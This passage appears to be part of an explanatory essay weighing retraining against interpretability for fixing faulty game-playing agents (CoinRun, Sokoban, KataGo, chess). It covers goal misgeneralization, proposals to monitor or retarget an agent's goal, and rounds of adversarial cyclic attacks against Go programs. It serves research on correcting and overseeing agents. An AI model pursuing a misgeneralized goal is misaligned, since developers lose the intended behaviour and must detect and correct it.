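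Work on language models also shows that one comparison may not settle the matter. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions two papers with opposing titles. *AxBench* claims in its title that even simple baselines steer language models better than sparse autoencoders do, and the reply to it claims in its title that sparse autoencoders can do better than simple baselines. The researchers who edited the maze and Sokoban agents didn't compare the edited agents with retrained ones, so this debate has hardly begun in research on games.

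Defenders of interpretability reply that the field is improving quickly. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls the pace of technical innovation incredible and says that the number of success stories is rising fast. A reader of Casper's post compared interpretability to electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in nearly every way at first but improved because people judged them separately for a while. The prospect of improvement is a good reason to fund the research, but a weaker reason to use interpretability on a faulty agent today, when retraining might already work.

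### Arguments for looking inside

Developers can see from failures that something is wrong, but not what to vary in the next set of training levels. Neel Nanda turned this difficulty into a research problem in *200 COP in MI*, part of a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Problem 8.7 is whether someone could build on the techniques used on the CoinRun agent to predict that it would ignore a misplaced coin. The original analysis missed this fault, so solving the problem would be progress.

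Nanda says his expertise is in language models rather than reinforcement learning, and he expects agents to be even harder to reverse-engineer than ordinary networks. He suggests starting with two very similar inputs that lead the agent to take actions that differ in an important way, then using methods such as activation patching to find the part of the network responsible for the difference.

This approach suits some faults better than others. For the coin fault, the obvious pair is a level with the coin at the end and the same level with the coin moved. The agent runs right in both, so there is no difference in behaviour to trace. Anyone who has made the pair has also already found the fault. Predicting the fault from ordinary levels would require a different test, such as blinding the agent to coins.

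Supporters of the mechanistic route also worry that retraining will correct the agent's play on the training examples without removing the cause of its mistakes. The best evidence is from Go, where agents that learned to resist some cyclic attacks kept losing to others. Training rewards the agent for winning from the positions it meets, whether it uses one general rule or several narrow ones. A developer who knew which computation was at fault could at least check whether retraining had changed it.

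Edits can have the same weakness, though. Blinding the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws only partly worked, because the network had other ways of detecting them. The Sokoban network stores the same direction of movement in several channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons. Each convolution moves information by only one square, so channels in different layers help a plan spread several squares in a single step. The network also uses separate channels for near and distant moves, which lets it plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later. A developer who edited only one of these channels could easily leave the fault in the others.

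### Correcting a goal directly

The most ambitious argument for the mechanistic route is that a developer who found an agent's goal could change it without collecting failures at all. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that identifying a network's goal will allow people to monitor for goal misgeneralization and correct it. John Wentworth had earlier proposed a general way of doing this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search":

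1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever it ought to pursue.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve a goal.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to achieve the chosen concept.

The proposal assumes that the network contains a concept close to the one the developer wants, and that its search process is general enough to work on a different goal. Wentworth says either assumption could fail. He also thinks the developer would probably have to express the target in the network's own concepts, rather than find it ready-made, and might have to repeat the retargeting during training while the search was still forming.

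Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied that trained networks probably won't work this way. Search takes a lot of computation, so training should favour rules of thumb that quickly produce a few good plans. If a network considers ten plans and picks the best, its success depends mostly on how it produces those ten. Changing how it chooses among them may then achieve little, because the ten may not include a plan that serves the new goal.

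Wentworth answered that rules of thumb can be general. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination, ignoring walls, is an estimate of the route's length. This estimate works for any two points, so it would still be useful after someone moved the goal. He also expects networks to use search repeatedly on smaller problems. The developer would retarget only the outermost search and let the network choose the smaller problems as before.

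Shah agreed that a network could plausibly have this structure but still expected most systems to be more specialised. Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program with many rules that help it judge whether a move is likely to win. If someone told it to collect as many pawns as possible, those rules would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. Someone replied that a retargeted system needn't be as good at its new goal as it was at its old one, as long as it is good enough.

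Wentworth leaves open the problem of choosing the right target, which games avoid because the intended goal is known. The CoinRun agent should get the coin. But it may have no usable representation of the coin near the end of its network, and an agent that has simply learned to move right may have no search to retarget. Shah's objection is also particularly strong for game-playing agents, because most of them trained on a single goal and nothing in training rewarded them for keeping their methods general.

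The Sokoban network is a better candidate for retargeting because its plans are easy to find, although it may have no separate plan score for a developer to change. A developer could instead change which colours the weights that start routes beside the targets respond to, which might make the agent push boxes towards something else.

That would be a poor test of retargeting, however, because changing the colours throughout the input weights is mathematically the same as recolouring the picture before the network sees it. A more convincing test would give the agent a different kind of goal, such as trapping every box in a corner. The network's learned tendency to avoid trapping boxes would interfere with that goal, just as Stockfish's rules for winning would interfere with collecting pawns.

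Shah also objected on practical grounds that retargeting requires a nearly complete understanding of the goal and the search, whereas other uses of interpretability need only a partial one. This favours monitoring over retargeting, since a probe can warn of an irreversible push in Sokoban even if nobody knows how the agent chose it.

### Whether editing can improve an agent

Hilton and colleagues ended their CoinRun article by asking whether editing could improve an agent or only make it worse. Later work suggests that it can improve one to a limited extent. Strengthening the Sokoban network's weights let it solve some larger levels that it had failed, and steering the chess network recovered many moves that its later layers had rejected.

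Neither result shows that the edited network is better overall. To answer the question fully, someone would have to edit an agent so that it fails less often on ordinary levels, without supplying the solution to each level, and then show that it has kept its other abilities.

The Sokoban edit would be an easy place to start. The standard collection has about 3,400 hard levels of the size the agent trained on. The original agent fails 57 per cent of them, so the margin of error for the difference between two agents is about 2.4 percentage points, or less if the tester compares results level by level. Running the original and edited agents on these levels would show whether strengthening the weights helps or harms ordinary play, unless the effect is very small. Adding an agent trained further with the same amount of computing would also provide the comparison with retraining that Geiger asks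 for.

### Computing and people's time

The two routes are hard to compare because they use different resources. Researchers usually report training in steps or GPU-days, and analysis by the number of features or channels people examined.

| Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Training a CoinRun agent from scratch with some coins moved | About 30 hours on one graphics processor |
| Retraining a CoinRun agent with ACE | 100,000 further steps, and one choice by a person |
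| Building the first cyclic positions for KataGo | Several hours of a person's time, plus the training |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go | 5,396 GPU-days |
| Judging features in 14 CoinRun agents | 224 judgements by two researchers; hours not reported |
| Labelling the Sokoban network's channels | 96 channels inspected by hand; hours not reported |

In CoinRun, retraining takes so little effort that analyzing the agent's mechanism is hard to justify. But in Go, finding new attacks takes the most effort, and a useful explanation of the mechanism could replace some of that search.

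Without reported hours, one can only estimate how much labour an analysis takes. If each channel took 15 minutes, the Sokoban network's 96 channels would take 24 hours. The 10,240 channels in a network with 40 layers of 256 channels would take 2,560 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A developer wouldn't usually need to label all of them. Wang and colleagues, for example, reduced their search in KataGo to two channels by comparing positions with complete and broken loops, though this approach requires someone to know which positions to compare.

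Programs can do some of the labelling. In four more Sokoban networks, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each channel predicted future moves. They used a score called AUC, which is the chance that the channel is more active on a square where a certain move will happen than on one where it won't, and labelled channels that scored above 0.95.

On the original network, the method recognised the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7 per cent. It would get that score if, for example, it picked 38 channels, 28 of them correctly, and missed another 10. This is accurate enough to show that other networks have a similar structure, but not for a precise edit. In the example, an edit based on the method's picks would change 10 wrong channels and leave 10 right ones unchanged.

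Hand labels need checking as well. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 simple features, such as the positions of boxes and the agent's future moves. The correlation was 66.4 per cent for box channels and 48.0 per cent for channels that combine several directions, not much higher than the 40.2 per cent for channels they had left unlabelled. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because the features can't capture how a plan develops or which routes the network has rejected. Even so, a developer should probably trust the box labels more than the combined ones.

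Analysis could also save computing time if it revealed a fault early in training. The Sokoban network trained for 2 billion steps, but the mechanism that makes competing routes suppress each other appeared after about 19 million, less than 1 per cent of the way through. A developer who inspected a network at that stage might be able to stop a bad run early. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had already studied the finished network. The presence of this mechanism also doesn't show whether the agent has the right goal.

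In 2026, AI systems can do much of the programming for either route, from building level generators to running tests on channels. None of the game studies discussed here measures how much labour this saves. Automation is likely to help most when a program can check the result, for example by changing a channel and seeing whether the agent moves as the label predicts. It does less to reduce the computing needed for retraining or for new adversaries, since an automated researcher still has to run the games. If labelling comes to take much less labour but retraining still takes as much computing, the mechanistic route will become more attractive for agents that need a lot of computing to train, but it will still offer little when retraining takes a weekend.

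### Size, architecture and access

The most detailed account of an agent's mechanism is of a network with only 1.29 million parameters. Current KataGo networks are many times larger, and the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million. A network's design may matter as well as its size. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report that a ResNet, a more ordinary kind of convolutional network, also represented a plan that affected its behaviour. However, they found that most of their other main results did not hold for it.

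Nanda suggests that training a second, perhaps smaller, network to copy the agent's outputs could make the analysis easier. He guesses that the copy would lack leftovers from early training that the agent no longer needs. But a copy trained on ordinary levels might match the agent on those levels without sharing its fault, so the developer would have to check that both fail in the same situations before using the copy to explain the agent.

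Some developers may prefer to choose a more readable design before training. Hilton and colleagues reduced an existing CoinRun network from 12 convolutional layers to 5. This change improved readability the most because the object-detecting features ended up mostly in one layer instead of spread across several. They also replaced one method of shrinking the picture with a smoother one.

The smaller network played about as well, but it seemed to need larger batches of training data. The researchers ran four times as many copies of the game at once as in the standard settings. They didn't report how much the changes added to the total computation used in training. To redesign an existing agent's network, a developer would have to train it again from scratch before starting the analysis.

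The routes also need different kinds of access. A tester who can run the agent for enough games can search for failures without seeing the weights, but some faster methods need the training log. Retraining usually requires the weights, the game, the reward and a working training program. Editing also requires the weights, but it can sometimes be done without the training program, which could matter to someone who has downloaded a published agent and can't reproduce its training. Someone without the weights can only add a rule outside the network, such as the one that stopped KataGo from passing too early.

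### A procedure for choosing

A developer doesn't have to commit to one route at the start. The following procedure begins with the cheaper tests and looks inside the network when those tests stop being useful:

1. Measure how often the fault occurs and how well the agent plays otherwise.
2. List the factors that stayed constant in training, and vary those that are cheap to change. If one exposes the fault, go to step 4.
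3. If none does, or if the failures have no clear pattern, compare the network's activations in similar situations that lead to different behaviour. Use the results to choose further changes to the game, and set a time limit for the analysis.
4. Retrain on situations that separate the intended behaviour from the faulty behaviour. Try an edit if retraining is impossible or very expensive.
5. Test whether the correction generalizes, and train a fresh adversary if the game has an opponent.
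6. If the fault returns in another form, look for a common cause before adding more examples.

#### A factor that is cheap to vary

A simple version of the procedure is enough for the misplaced coin. The developer can move the coin, observe the failure within minutes and retrain with coins in many places. Moving more coins takes almost no extra work, so the developer can move them in more than 2 per cent of levels if a larger share works better. If the agent took months to train, the developer should try further training from the existing weights before starting again.

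Looking inside the network is optional here. If the retrained agent still missed some coins, a coin probe could help show whether it fails to recognise them or recognises them and does something else. Editing the network would be hard to justify unless the developer had no way to train it.

#### A fault with an unknown cause

The Sokoban agent sometimes switches to a worse plan for no apparent reason when someone moves it by one square. The developer can first give it extra thinking steps. If it then stops choosing the worse plan, it probably needed more time, and making it wait before it moves may be enough.

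If the worse plan remains, the two starting positions are the kind of pair Nanda recommends. The developer can copy the activations of one channel at a time from the run with the good plan into the run with the bad one. With 100 pairs and 96 channels, this takes 9,600 runs, which is manageable for such a small network. If copying a few channels usually restores the good plan, the developer may be able to tell from their activations what the positions have in common, and can then build more levels of that kind to test the idea.

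The developer may also find that dozens of channels each make a small difference, or that the important ones are among the 21 that nobody could label. An edit would then be mostly guesswork. When the time limit runs out, the developer should collect as many of these failures as possible and retrain on them, keeping some back for testing. Retraining might leave part of the cause in place, but so might a longer analysis.

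#### An opponent who adapts

For a Go program with the cyclic weakness, the developer should first retrain on the known attack, since people can learn it from published games, and then train a new adversary against the retrained program. If the new adversary wins with a different cyclic attack, adding that attack to the training games will probably stop this adversary too, but experience with KataGo gives little reason to expect it to stop the next one.

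An explanation could save the most here. The nine rounds of attack and defence each took about 600 GPU-days. If a developer expected to need another nine rounds and thought an analysis had a 10 per cent chance of making them unnecessary, the analysis would be worth up to about 540 GPU-days, or the equivalent in salaries. The 10 per cent is only an assumption, but even an analysis that will probably fail can be worth trying when the alternative takes this much compute.

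The developer could start by using activation patching to find which layers cause the agent to misjudge loops. If the same layers are responsible for many kinds of loop, the developer could try editing them or choosing training positions that trigger their errors. If the layers differ from loop to loop, a single edit is unlikely to work, and the money would be better spent on making attacks cheaper to find. Either way, the new adversary should start from the strongest earlier one and have at least as much computing power as it did, because a real attacker could do the same.
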